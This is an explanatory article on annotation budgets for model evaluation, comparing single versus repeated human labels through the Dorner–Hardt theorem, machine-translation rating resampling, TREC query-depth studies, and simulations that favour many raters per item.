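A benchmark usually compares many classifiers. Suppose one is better than all the others by at least ε. The probability that any rival beats it on the test set is at most the sum of the probabilities for each rival (the *union bound*). If each probability is at most 0.3%, the chance that at least one of 16 rivals beats it is at most 4.8%. Because each probability falls exponentially with the number of items, the number of rivals that a test set can handle grows exponentially, and a faster rate of decay increases that number greatly.

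Dorner and Hardt illustrate this with an example in which the best classifier leads its rivals by 10 points, the rivals and the raters are each right 75% of the time, the budget is 1,500 labels and the accepted chance of error is 5%. With one label per item, Cramér's theorem guarantees a correct winner among more than 17 classifiers. With three labels per item, that number falls to three, and with five, the theorem narrowly fails to guarantee a correct winner even between two. Hoeffding's inequality cannot guarantee a correct winner between two in any of these designs. Because its guarantee is loose, evaluators who use it to decide when they have enough data, as *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons* (2021) does, pay for labels they don't need.

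The union bound covers only the choice of the best classifier. A design that makes the correct order more likely for every pair of classifiers also raises the expected Kendall's tau of the whole ranking. Applying the theorem to the whole ranking therefore requires its conditions to hold for every pair.

### Whose answer is correct

In the theorem, the correct label is the one that most of the rater population would choose. If 51% of people would call a comment toxic, then "toxic" is correct, the other 49% are wrong, and a classifier that labels the comment non-toxic loses a full point.

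Many researchers reject accuracy against the majority label as a target. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) argues that the usual practice neglects genuine variation, which can come from subjectivity or from several plausible answers. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed work from seven research venues and criticise the treatment of disagreement as technical noise. Dorner and Hardt agree that one label is not enough to understand how people see an item, and limit their claim to benchmarks that judge a classifier only by its accuracy against the majority label. The objection applies at least as much to collecting three labels and keeping only the majority one. It does count against using the theorem as a guide for subjective tasks. Later simulations that favour many raters per item use a different target.

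When the target is an expert's answer, most raters may get certain items wrong, and voting then makes those labels worse. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) explains that adding voters makes the majority more likely to choose whichever answer was already more likely, so overall accuracy can fall. Suppose raters are always right on 60% of items and right only 37.5% of the time on the others. A single label is then right 75% of the time, and a majority of three 72.7%. The theorem excludes items that most raters get wrong by requiring q to be above one half on every item.

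Even where that holds, voting helps less if accuracy varies across items. Raters who are always right on half of the items and right 60% of the time on the other half average 80%, but a majority vote of three such raters is right only 82.4% of the time, against 89.6% if every item were equally hard. With 1,500 labels, this lowers the chance of picking the better classifier from 62% to 60%. The worked case therefore favoured voting as much as possible by assuming equal accuracy on every item.

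### Errors that favour the worse classifier

The most important condition is that labels be at least as accurate on items where only the better classifier is right as on items where only the worse one is. Dorner and Hardt think this usually holds, because the items the better classifier gets wrong tend to be difficult, and raters make more mistakes on them too. The condition can fail if the worse classifier was trained on part of the test set and learned its label errors.

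Between close classifiers, a small violation is enough. In the case with 1,500 labels, only the better classifier is right on 16.2% of items and only the worse one on 15.2%. Suppose the labels are 79% accurate on the first group and 81% on the second. The better classifier's average lead per item is then

0.162 × 0.58 − 0.152 × 0.62 = −0.0003

where 0.58 and 0.62 are the values of 2q − 1 for the two groups. The worse classifier now leads, and the more single labels the evaluator buys, the more certainly they pick it. A majority of three is right 88.6% of the time on the first group and 90.5% on the second, which puts the better classifier ahead by 0.0019 per item. At 1,500 labels the two designs pick correctly about 49% and 53% of the time, but with an unlimited budget single labels would always be wrong and votes of three always right.

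Dorner and Hardt call their conditions "not particularly restrictive", partly because single labels still did better in two thirds of the settings in their search that violated this condition. But the search spaced the accuracies evenly, so most of its pairs of classifiers were far apart in accuracy. The tolerable difference in label accuracy is the measured gap divided by the share of items on which the classifiers differ, which here is 0.006/0.314, or 1.9 percentage points, so the condition is worth checking when two classifiers are nearly tied.

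This also helps to reconcile the theorem with *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, which warns that label errors can destabilise benchmarks. Label errors unrelated to the classifiers' errors shrink every gap between classifiers without changing their order, and labelling more items compensates for the smaller gaps. But if one classifier shares the label errors, the order can change, and labelling more items then strengthens the evidence for the wrong order.

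Adding votes cannot remove errors that all the raters share, either. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared human votes with the verdicts of AI judges on 23 pairs of systems between which people had a clear preference. On 22 of the pairs, 25 verdicts from one judge, Haiku 4.5, were enough to reliably match the human preference, while eight pairs needed 50 or more human votes. Three other judges failed to match it on 6, 8 and 16 pairs at any sample size tested. On those pairs, their verdicts favored the wrong system or barely favored either, so collecting more would not have helped.

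The second condition is that item difficulty must not vary much more among the items where only the worse classifier is right than among those where only the better one is. Voting gains less when some items are much harder than others, so with such an imbalance the vote would credit the worse classifier less often, and voting could do better than the theorem allows.

### When to collect more than one label

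Dorner and Hardt name three exceptions to their advice, including cases where someone suspects that the conditions above are violated and cases where unlabelled data costs money. For the first, they offer an online calculator that gives the exact probabilities. For the second, the cost formula from the previous section shows why repeating labels can be worthwhile.

The third exception is an evaluator who cares more about a classifier's accuracy than about its rank. With single labels that are right 80% of the time, classifiers with true accuracies of 81% and 80% score 68.6% and 68.0% on average. The order is right, but both scores are far too low, and adding items does not raise them. A majority vote of three labels per item raises them to 74.6% and 73.8%, which is still too low. An evaluator who knew q could correct the scores by arithmetic, but estimating q requires repeated labels on at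 least some items, or a set of items with known answers.

They also recommend collecting several labels per item on a small sample at the start of a project, to find out where raters disagree and why. The designer can then rewrite the instructions or assign certain items to raters with the right expertise, until most raters get each item right. The remaining budget should go to single labels only after that.

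The theorem is about which labels to buy, and it doesn't justify discarding labels already collected. In the worked case, with three labels on each of 500 items, the majority vote picks the better classifier 62% of the time, compared with 59% when using only the first label of each item.

The theorem also doesn't settle how to label training data. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (2025) describes a pattern in which using every label separately is more efficient if the model can fully represent the uncertainty in the labels, while aggregated labels seem more robust if it can't. The paper leaves open which problems need aggregation.

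### More than two categories

A rater who picks the better of two chatbot answers is giving a binary label, so the theorem also bears on comparisons of reward models, which learn to predict such choices and help to train chatbots. But many tasks have more than two categories, and Dorner and Hardt leave open whether the theorem extends to them.

The analysis is harder with more than two categories. Raters may confuse some categories more than others, so a single accuracy q no longer describes them. The voting rule also starts to matter, because the label with the most votes may still lack a majority. When there are many possible wrong answers, two raters who agree are probably both right, and Dorner and Hardt think it conceivable that plurality voting benefits enough from such agreement to make repeated labels competitive with single labels. They also think it conceivable that collecting a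 third label only when the first two disagree would be competitive, even with two categories.

Some experimental evidence suggests that noisy labels can preserve the ranking of models when there are many categories. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes ImageNot, a dataset with the same scale and number of classes as ImageNet, the standard image-recognition benchmark. ImageNet was carefully curated by people, whereas ImageNot's images were selected from a web crawl by the text of their captions. Popular image-recognition models still ranked in the same order on both. According to the institute, this finding inspired the theorem. The experiment did not compare one label with several at the same cost, so it is stronger evidence for using noisy labels than for K = 1.

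## Experiments that resample real ratings

The variance formula and Dorner and Hardt's theorem both favour one rating per item, but they rely on assumptions about how raters err. A direct test would run the same evaluation many times under each design and compare how consistently each produces the same ranking. This would be far too expensive with professional raters, so researchers collect several ratings per item once and simulate many smaller studies by sampling from them. For example, if three people have rated every item, picking one of the three ratings at random for each item simulates one single-rated study, and repeating the process simulates another.

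### Three translators for every document

Riley and colleagues used this method on machine translation. For 181 English documents from the 2022 WMT contest, they took 15 systems' translations into German and 13 systems' translations into Chinese. Each count includes one human translation. For German, they kept only the first ten segments (usually sentences) of each document. Three professional translators rated every system's version of every document, which gave about 59,000 segment ratings for German and 79,000 for Chinese.

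The translators used *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM), a scheme in which raters mark each error and label its type and severity instead of choosing a score. Fixed weights convert the errors into penalty points, and the system with the fewest points per segment ranks first.

For German, seven raters rotated through seven groups of about 26 documents each, so each rater's partners changed. For Chinese, two fixed teams of three each rated half the documents. To simulate a study, Riley and colleagues sampled some of the documents and assigned them to raters under the rule they were testing, using only ratings those raters had actually given. Most of their results come from 250 simulated studies for each design and size.

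### Stable ranking probability

To compare designs, they defined *stable ranking probability*, the chance that a repeat of a study puts every pair of systems that differed significantly in the first study, at the 5% level, in the same order. The differences in the repeat don't have to be significant. The probability is the share of all ordered pairs of studies run in the same way in which the second study meets this condition. The order matters because the second study may confirm the first without the reverse being true.

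This standard is strict. Thirteen systems make 78 pairs. If a study finds 60 of them significant, and each independently has a 99% chance of keeping its order in a repeat, the repeat passes only 55% of the time. Kendall's tau over the same 60 pairs would average 0.98. Riley and colleagues chose the strict measure because most pairs in their data were so far apart that nearly every simulated study ordered them correctly, which kept tau within a narrow range. They also tried about a dozen other measures, including tau, and reached the same conclusions with all of them.

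Under this measure, a study that finds no significant differences counts as perfectly stable because a repeat has nothing to contradict. A noisy design can therefore look better than it is.

### One rating or two

Riley and colleagues compared single-rated studies of n documents with double-rated studies of n/2 documents, so that both used the same number of ratings. They also had to limit how often the simulated studies reused the same ratings, because sharing ratings makes two studies more likely to agree.

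Suppose the budget is 60 document ratings per system, drawn from a collection with three ratings per document. If two single-rated studies use the same 60 documents, each document has a one-in-three chance of getting the same rater in both, so the studies share 20 ratings on average. If two double-rated studies use the same 30 documents, each study draws two of the three raters for every document. The two draws have 4/3 raters in common on average, so the studies share 40 of their 60 ratings. Double rating would look more repeatable only because the collection held three ratings per document.

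Riley and colleagues solved this by drawing new documents for every simulated study. Two random sets of 60 documents out of 181 have about 20 in common, which makes 6.6 shared ratings. Two sets of 30 have about 5 in common, which also makes 6.6 shared ratings (5 × 4/3). The remaining overlap makes both designs look somewhat more stable than they would with entirely new documents, but it doesn't favour either.

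Under these conditions the single-rated studies were consistently more stable, even though the quirk in the measure should have helped the double-rated studies, because they are noisier according to the variance formula. Riley and colleagues conclude that a fixed budget is best used to rate more items, a rule that Zouhar and colleagues also follow.

### Which rater gets which item

In the same simulations, stability could depend heavily on how translations were assigned to raters. For German, it was about twice as high with pseudo-side-by-side grouping, where one rater judges every system's translation of a document, as with unconstrained assignment. Giving each rater equal numbers of translations from every system, but from different documents, also helped greatly, though generally less.

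Evaluators who have already collected ungrouped ratings can partly correct them by normalising each rater's scores. Riley and colleagues subtracted each rater's average from that rater's scores and divided by the spread of the scores. For Chinese, this could close the gap with the grouped studies. They recommend it only weakly, because it helps most in studies that don't follow their other recommendations.

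German studies were more stable when the documents were divided evenly among the raters than when a few people did most of the work, but Chinese studies were more stable when the workload was very uneven. Riley and colleagues attribute this to the pattern of disagreement described earlier. The Chinese raters differed widely on single documents but largely agreed once they had judged many. A study in which one person rates almost half of the documents therefore reaches about the same ranking whoever that person is, while an even split gives each rater fewer documents, which makes their overall judgments more erratic. The German raters disagreed more about the overall ranking, so it mattered more which of them did the work.

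The resampling may also have contributed to the Chinese result. Two teams of three raters each rated half of the Chinese documents, so there are only nine ways to assign a single rater to each half. About one in nine pairs of such studies would have identical ratings and agree perfectly. When the documents are divided evenly among the raters, pairs of studies share as many ratings on average, but the overlap is spread across all pairs. The Chinese result is thus weak evidence for relying on a few raters. Riley and colleagues themselves recommend equal shares, together with clear guidelines and training to reduce disagreement on single documents.

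### How far the translation result reaches

With three ratings per item, Riley and colleagues could compare one rating with two, but not with five or ten. They couldn't test three either, because a study that used all three would have had no other ratings to swap in. The variance formula implies that the loss keeps growing with K, but the experiment didn't test this.

The researchers also used professional raters who do this work regularly, and they warn that the advice may apply less to inexperienced raters. Under the variance formula, noisier ratings alone would not change the advice unless new items cost extra.

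The most important limit is that a stable ranking may not be accurate. Sorting the systems alphabetically, for example, would give a perfectly stable ranking. Riley and colleagues acknowledge that a design with less variance could also be biased away from the true ranking. Their simulated studies all draw on the same six or seven people, so if one of them prefers a certain system, that preference tends to recur across studies and looks like agreement. The simulations cannot show how much the ranking would change with different translators.

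### Scores for single sentences

Riley and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that seems to contradict them. Graham, Mathur and Baldwin (2015) concluded in *Accurate Evaluation of Segment-level Machine Translation Metrics* that a translated sentence needs about 15 ratings. They needed a trustworthy human score for each sentence because they wanted to find out which automatic metrics score individual sentences well.

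They had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rate 280 Spanish–English translations 40 times each, then repeated the whole collection. This took some 64,000 ratings, of which about 22,000 remained after they removed careless workers and quality checks. They then compared average scores from the two rounds:

| Ratings per translation | Correlation between the two rounds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
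| 5 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.86 |
| 15 | 0.91 |
| 40 | 0.97 |

The smaller collections for three other language pairs also reached 0.9 at about 15 ratings.

These correlations lie close to K/(K + 1.44), as expected if the noise in a single rating has 1.44 times the variance of the translations' true scores. If the variance between translations is 1 and the budget is 600 ratings, rating 40 translations 15 times each gives the system's average a standard error of √((1 + 1.44/15)/40) = 0.17. Rating 600 translations once each gives √(2.44/600) = 0.06. The first design scores individual sentences well but estimates the system's average much less precisely. Graham and colleagues note that averaging over many segments can partly overcome inconsistent judgements when the aim is to evaluate whole systems.

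A study of paintings also shows that ranking individual items requires several raters. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, to rate 150 paintings from 1 to 5 on five aspects such as composition and brush technique. They then checked how well smaller groups of these experts reproduced the ranking by all five.

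The correlations look high, but the smaller panel's ratings are also part of the full panel's. If the experts' scores had nothing to do with each other, the average of k of them would still correlate at about √(k/5) with the average of all five. The useful comparison is with that baseline:

| Experts kept | Rank correlation with all five | Baseline for unrelated raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
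| 3 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Even when the ranking used ratings from four of the five experts, only about seven of the top ten paintings stayed in the top ten. Adding more paintings would not have helped, because each painting's place in the ranking depends on its own ratings.

The same experts also compared paintings in pairs, and the resulting rankings were more robust. One expert's comparisons correlated at 0.86 with the full panel's, compared with 0.79 for ratings. But the comparisons took 108 hours of expert time, while the ratings took about seven. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage in control experiments with equal numbers of judgements.

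### What a second look adds

A second rater can correct the first rater's work instead of giving an independent rating to average with it. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) gave professional translators finished sets of error marks and let them delete, change or add marks. The marks came from the translator reviewing them, another translator or an automatic system, and the reviewers weren't told which.

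The main gain from review was finding errors that the first pass had missed. Translators who reviewed their own work kept more than 80% of their marks but added 30% more for Chinese–English and 41% more for English–German. When they reviewed a colleague's work, they deleted 20–25% of the marks and added over 50% more. Agreement between separate groups of raters also rose. For English–German, two raters working from scratch agreed 57% of the time on which of two translations was better, or that they were equal. After both sets of marks had been reviewed, agreement rose to 66%. For Chinese–English, it rose from 53% to 57%.

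Reviewers may trust existing annotations too readily. Riley and colleagues added false major errors to the annotations of one document per language pair, and reviewers left 13% of them in place for Chinese–English and 25% for English–German. A few reviewers accounted for much of this, including one who kept 79%.

The experiment didn't test whether reviewing an existing rating is more useful than rating a new item. In the running example, with an interaction variance of 1 and a noise variance of 4, a review that takes as long as a new rating halves the number of items. For a ranking, reviewing is better only if it reduces the sum of the two variances from 5 to below 2.5, which requires a noise variance below 1.5. Averaging two independent ratings reduces it to 2. Riley and colleagues recommend reviewed human marks mainly for building test sets for automatic metrics, where, as in Graham's experiment,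 each item's label has to be right.

Starting from a machine's marks, by contrast, requires no second person. Translators who corrected automatic marks agreed better with the reviewed human marks than translators who started from nothing, and they took 2% to 12% less time. This improves each rating without taking money from new items, at least with automatic systems as good as the two in the experiment.

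### Many queries or many judgements per query

People who evaluate search engines face a similar choice. They send the same queries to every system and have people judge whether the returned documents are relevant. They can spend the budget on many queries with a few judged documents each, or on few queries with many. Each further judgement on a query concerns a new document, so it isn't strictly a repeated rating, but all the judgements on that query share its peculiarities. A system that happens to handle the query badly will score worse for it however many documents people judge.

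The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up the Million Query Track at its Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) partly to test whether many shallow judgements or fewer thorough ones are better, according to its *Overview* of the 2008 edition. In *Evaluation Over Thousands of Queries*, Carterette, Pavlu and colleagues analysed the first edition, from 2007. Assessors judged about 40 documents for each of more than 1,700 queries, and the researchers used these judgements to compare 24 systems. They then took subsets of the queries and judgements to find which combination needed the least assessor effort to reach a Kendall's tau of 0.9 with the ranking from 1,000 queries at 40 judgements each.

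They counted the time spent on preparing queries as well as on judging. An assessor needed about five minutes to write down what a query was looking for, and about 21 seconds per document after that:

| Judgements per query | Queries needed | Total judgements | Assessor hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 600 | 6,000 | 85 |
| 20 | 250 | 5,000 | 50 |
| 40 | 200 | 8,000 | 63 |

(Carterette and colleagues print 44 hours for the middle row, but their formula gives that figure for 220 queries, not 250.) With only five judgements per query, tau stopped at 0.87 even with all 1,000 queries, so the design that took the least time was in the middle. Preparing a query took as long as about 14 judgements, and when items take that long to prepare, under the cost formula it is also best to collect more than one rating on each. The shallowest design also suffered because five documents reveal little about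 how well a system's whole list of results answers a query.

Here too, the number of queries needed depended on the goal. With one of the two methods for choosing documents, ranking the systems reliably took 40 queries, while estimating their scores equally reliably took 170.

Kutlu, Elsayed and Lease (2018), in *Intelligent topic selection for low-cost information retrieval evaluation*, noted that earlier comparisons had picked queries at random. They trained a program on older test collections to choose queries that would rank systems well, and tested it on two TREC collections with 100 and 149 queries. Judging more queries with fewer judgements on each nearly always gave a better ranking when the queries were random, but judging fewer queries could be better when the program chose them. On a budget of 20 assessor hours, the chosen subset gave a better ranking than the full set in both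 collections, and at 30 hours it did so in the larger one. At 40 hours, about 100 of the 149 queries did roughly as well as all of them.

Preparation time strengthened the case for collecting more judgements on fewer queries. If each query takes ten minutes to prepare and the budget is 40 hours, preparing all 149 queries uses 25 hours and leaves time for about 24 judgements on each, while preparing 50 selected queries leaves time for about 150 on each. In this case Kutlu and colleagues obtained a tau of 0.868 with all the queries and 0.888 with the 50. When preparation took up to about five minutes per query, it was still better to use many queries with few judgements each. NIST has traditionally spent about four hours on each query, so preparing ten queries its way would use the whole 40 hours and leave no time for judging.

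Organisers still choose breadth when reading is the main expense. In the 2024 TREC track on retrieval-augmented generation, 45 submitted systems answered questions with sentences that cited up to 20 web passages each. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) explain in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* that they could not afford to have people check every citation. They checked only the first passage that each sentence cited so that they could cover more questions, and collected almost 11,000 human judgements on 36 questions.

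The organisers did not test the alternative, and checking one passage per sentence means the evaluation cannot detect a system that adds irrelevant citations after a good first one. The track scores answers on precision, which falls when a system adds citations that don't support the sentence, and on recall, which falls when sentences lack support. Under this rule, the two scores are identical for any answer that cites something in every sentence. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) report in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* that the organisers kept the rule for 2025.

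## Simulations in which many raters per item do better

Few datasets have enough ratings per item to test designs with ten or a hundred raters, so two overlapping groups of researchers, led by Homan and Pandita, simulated the ratings. They concluded that a fixed budget is often better spent on many raters for few items, which seems to contradict both the theorem on single labels and the resampling of translation ratings. Most of the conflict arises because the studies use different definitions of a good model and different ways of scoring a model against its raters.

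### How the simulations work

Homan and colleagues started from seven datasets of subjective ratings, covering toxic comments, hate speech, offensive tweets, misogyny, abuse of chatbots and product reviews. Most have between three and six ratings per item. For each dataset they fitted a *response model*, which generates artificial ratings that resemble the real ones. The model first draws a mean and a spread for each new item from distributions that match those in the dataset. It then draws any number of ratings for that item from a bell curve with that mean and spread, moving any value outside the scale to the nearest end.

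Each simulated study has N items, and each item gets K simulated human ratings (the *gold* set), K responses from model A and K from model B. Model A's responses come from the same distribution as the raters', so A is an ideal model. For model B, the simulator shifts each item's mean by a random amount between −ε and ε, so B is worse than A, and a larger ε makes the gap bigger. The budget N × K counts only the human ratings, but raising K also raises the number of responses from each model.

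The researchers then scored both models against the gold set, for example by *mean absolute error* (MAE), the distance between the model's average response to an item and the raters' average response, averaged over items. They generated 10,000 such studies, plus others in which they mixed A's and B's responses together so that no real difference remained. A study's p-value is the share of mixed studies with a result at least as extreme. Because A really is better, a better design has a lower average p-value, and the researchers counted a design as sufficient when that average fell below 5%.

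Pandita and colleagues adapted the method to categorical ratings. Their simulator gives each item its own probability for every category and draws answers from those probabilities. They fitted it to toxicity labels, the chatbot-safety dataset DICES, two questions about job-related tweets, and D3code, in which raters from 21 countries judged offensiveness. They compared A and B on four metrics. *Accuracy* is the share of items on which the model's most common answer matches the raters' most common answer. *Total variation* is the sum, over all categories, of the absolute difference between the category's share of the model's answers and its share of the raters' answers. *Wins* is the share of items on which A comes closer to the raters than B does. *KL divergence* also measures the distance between two distributions, and becomes very large when a model almost never gives an answer that many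 people give.

### Budgets and raters per item

Homan and colleagues found that five to ten responses per item were too few for many common metrics. With ε = 0.1, detecting the difference by MAE took from 2,000 ratings for toxicity to 100,000 for hate speech about Brexit. On six of the seven datasets, the lowest p-value came at K = 100 responses per item, the highest value in their tables. With 1,000 items, MAE needed at least 25 raters per item, and they note that test sets with 25,000 or more annotations are rare. They conclude that Wins benefits more from extra items, although in the same tables it also did best at K = 100 on six datasets.

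Pandita and colleagues needed far fewer ratings, partly because they introduced larger errors. For every dataset, at least one metric detected the difference with 1,000 ratings or fewer, and the best K at that budget was nearly always above 10. The following table gives the smallest sufficient budget for ε = 0.3 and, in brackets, the K with the lowest p-value at that budget:

| Dataset | Accuracy | Total variation | Wins | KL divergence |
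|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (200) |
| DICES | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) | 1,000 (20) | 1,000 (300) |
| D3code | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) | 2,500 (60) | 1,000 (100) |
| Jobs, question 1 | 250 (1) | 250 (40) | 250 (1) | 250 (1) |
| Jobs, question 3 | 500 (100) | 250 (240) | 500 (80) | 500 (500) |

For accuracy, one or two ratings per item did best on four of the five datasets, as the theorem would suggest. The exception has twelve categories. In further simulations with invented, unbalanced data, the best number of ratings per item (K) for accuracy was 1 with two categories, 2 with three, 4 with four, 10 with five and 80 with twelve. Dorner and Hardt left open whether their theorem holds beyond two categories, and these results suggest that it may not. The results aren't conclusive, because the simulated models also pool their own K answers.

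Some of the large values of K leave almost no items. With K = 500, 500 ratings cover only one tweet, and with K = 120, 1,000 ratings cover about eight comments. One tweet is enough in the simulation because the parameters fitted to the job tweets make all items nearly identical. Real tweets differ, so nobody could safely choose between two models from just one.

The bracketed values also depend on using p-values as the criterion. At the same budgets, confidence intervals were narrowest with K between 1 and 8 for total variation, and with K = 1 for accuracy and Wins. Only KL divergence had its narrowest intervals at 80 or 100 ratings per item. For total variation, a larger K widens both the interval and the gap between the models, so the p-value can still fall.

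Pandita and colleagues also report how often A scored better than B, which is closer to what an evaluator wants to know. For toxicity labels, a budget of 2,500 and ε = 0.2, the results were:

| Ratings per item (K) | Items (N) | A better by accuracy | A better by total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 86% | 86% |
| 5 | 500 | 70% | 78% |
| 10 | 250 | 65% | 77% |
| 25 | 100 | 56% | 77% |
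| 100 | 25 | 41% | 82% |
| 250 | 10 | 23% | 87% |

The figures in the first row are equal because, with one response each, both metrics just count the items on which the model and the rater agree. Accuracy falls below 50% at the bottom probably because two models often tie on so few items, and a tie doesn't count as a win for A. For total variation, the customary five ratings per item did worse than either one or 250, and 250 raters did only one percentage point better than one. This is much weaker support for many raters than the p-values seem to give.

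### The same raters on many items

Both simulators draw every rating independently, as if each came from a new person, so they leave out raters' lasting preferences. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) resampled real ratings with rater identifiers instead of drawing from fitted distributions. In DICES, every rater judged every conversation, so the researchers drew one set of raters and used it for all the items. In the toxicity data, the same people judged batches of 20 comments, so the researchers drew whole batches and then raters within them. They compared these designs with one that draws new raters for each item. They made model B by copying model A and randomly changing a fraction ε of the responses.

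Following the raters raised the p-values and the budgets. With ε = 0.2, the smallest sufficient budgets, again with the best K in brackets, were:

| Dataset and metric | Raters drawn afresh for each item | Raters followed across items |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, accuracy | 25,000 (20) | not reached with 50,000 |
| DICES, MAE | 1,000 (80) | 2,500 (100) |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 1,000 (1) | 5,000 (1) |
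| Toxicity, MAE | 1,000 (8) | 2,500 (10) |

MAE here is the average absolute difference between two distributions of labels, so it behaves like total variation. The best number of raters per item, K, often rose with the budget, and Pandita and colleagues recommend that dataset creators consider having more people respond to each input. For accuracy on the toxicity data, however, K = 1 remained best and only the number of items grew.

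Every rater in the DICES design judges every item, so adding people always raises K. The experiment didn't test adding people while keeping one rating per item, which is possible when different people rate different items. The result therefore doesn't show that each item needs more raters.

Results for large values of K are also less informative than they appear. Each toxic comment had about five ratings, and the researchers sampled with replacement, so a design with K = 40 repeats each rating about eight times. It estimates how those five people split and adds no information about other raters. The researchers acknowledge that this oversampling is an imperfect proxy for larger rater pools.

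Resampling the data also gave different results from fitting distributions to it. For accuracy on D3code with ε = 0.3, simulations with fitted distributions needed 2,500 ratings and did best with K = 2, while resampling needed 10,000 and did best with K = 100, even with raters drawn afresh for each item. On DICES, the best K for accuracy was 1 with fitted distributions and 40 with resampling. Because the best K differed this much on the same datasets, an evaluator shouldn't take a specific K from either study without checking it on their own data.

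### Two meanings of "better"

The two sides may disagree because they have different targets. Suppose that 60% of people consider a comment toxic. One model always labels it toxic, and another does so 60% of the time. Dorner and Hardt use the majority label, under which the first model is always right and the second is right 60% of the time. Homan, Pandita and their colleagues use the distribution of answers, under which the second model is perfect and the first is overconfident. More data cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about what a model ought to do.

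If the goal is to match the distribution of raters' responses, single ratings can favour the wrong model. The overconfident model matches a randomly chosen rater 60% of the time, and the faithful model only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. With one response per item, only agreement can be measured, so the overconfident model scores higher, and adding items makes that result more certain. With ten responses per item, the overconfident model's total variation from the raters averages 0.80, against about 0.35 for the faithful model, so the faithful model correctly ranks first.

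The simulations contain no such overconfident model, since B is always a distorted copy of A. This is why one rating per item was still enough to pick the better model 86% of the time in the toxicity simulation. The simulations may therefore understate how many raters an evaluator needs when the competing models are overconfident.

The number of raters needed to describe a distribution depends on which feature of it matters. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) used ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 language-understanding questions with 100 real ratings each, to train models on the distributions of answers from random subsets of the raters and test them against the full 100. Ten raters per item gave 87–95% of the possible improvement in KL divergence, but predicting which items people disagree about took 20 to 50. These results are for training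 labels, so they don't show how to build a test set, but unlike the simulations, they don't depend on an assumed distribution of ratings.

How the metric treats sampling error also matters, because a different target cannot be the whole explanation. Translation contests use an average score, which also describes what raters think as a group rather than the majority's answer, yet the variance formula still favours one rating per item there.

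### Errors that more items do not remove

Take an item on which raters split evenly between two answers, and a model that reproduces the split perfectly. The true distance between the model and the raters is 0. If one rater and the model each answer once, they agree half of the time, for a total variation of 0. Otherwise each answer has a share of 1 in one sample and 0 in the other, and the absolute differences add up to 2. (Many textbooks halve this sum, but Pandita and colleagues do not.) The average score is therefore 1.0 for a perfect model. With more responses on each side, it falls slowly:

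| Responses per item (K) | Average total variation | True distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0 |

For large K the average is close to 2/√(πK), which gives 0.36 at K = 10.

Adding items does not reduce this error. A million such items with one response each still average 1.0. In an average of ordinary scores, ratings that are too high on some items offset ratings that are too low on others. Absolute differences are never negative, so chance differences on separate items cannot cancel.

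Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, met the same problem when they compared language models' imitations of survey respondents with real polls. They calculated the score that a perfect imitation would get. On a question with four equally popular answers, its total variation (the halved version) would average about 0.15 against a group of 20 respondents and 0.07 against 100. They subtracted this noise floor from every result because it would otherwise make small groups look harder to imitate.

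A floor that was the same for both models would drop out of a comparison. But sampling error also hides much of the difference between the models. Suppose the responses to each item have a standard deviation of 1, for raters and models alike. Model A's mean is exactly right on every item, while model B's is 0.2 too high on half of the items and 0.2 too low on the other half. The true gap in MAE is 0.2. With 2,500 ratings, a normal approximation gives:

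| Ratings per item (K) | Items (N) | Measured gap in MAE | Chance that A scores better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 0.011 | 70% |
| 3 | 833 | 0.019 | 81% |
| 10 | 250 | 0.035 | 94% |
| 100 | 25 | 0.097 | over 99% |

With one response per item, the difference between a model's answer and a rater's has a standard deviation of 1.4, seven times B's error of 0.2. A shift that small moves the answer towards the rater's nearly as often as away from it, so it barely changes the average distance. Ten responses per item triple the measured gap and cut the noise on each item to a third. Together these changes raise the ratio of the gap to its standard error by a factor of about nine, while having a tenth as many items lowers it by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. In Dorner and Hardt's setting, voting had to widen the gap by more than √K to be better than labelling more items, and it never did. Here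 the gap grows by nearly √K and the noise shrinks as well, so collecting more ratings per item is better.

The gain depends on the kind of error B makes. B's average score is the same as A's, so ranking the two by average score, as in a translation contest, would show no difference with any design. Homan and colleagues' simulator also shifts items up and down equally, so its models differ mainly in how well they match the raters on individual items. If B were instead 0.2 too low on every item, the variance formula would apply to a ranking by average score, and one rating per item would be at least as good as ten.

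Even for matching opinion on individual items, many raters are not always necessary. Let each model give one fixed prediction per item, a for model A and b for model B, and use the squared distance to the rating r instead of the absolute distance. The difference between the two models' errors is then

(b − r)² − (a − r)² = b² − a² − 2r(b − a)

The rating appears only multiplied by a fixed number, so ratings that are too high and too low do cancel across items. The average difference is correct even when K = 1. Repeating ratings only reduces the noise and leaves room for fewer items, so the earlier argument for single ratings applies again. If 60% of raters call a comment toxic, a model that gives a probability of 60% has an average squared error of 0.24 against single ratings, and one that gives 100% has 0.40, so single ratings now rank the two correctly.

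The same holds for KL divergence if each model states a fixed probability for every answer. The part of the formula that isn't linear in the ratings depends only on the raters, so it is the same for both models and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Pandita and colleagues did not test this case, and they say their simulator doesn't cover models that output probabilities. In their KL divergence results, the evaluator has to estimate each model's distribution from K answers.

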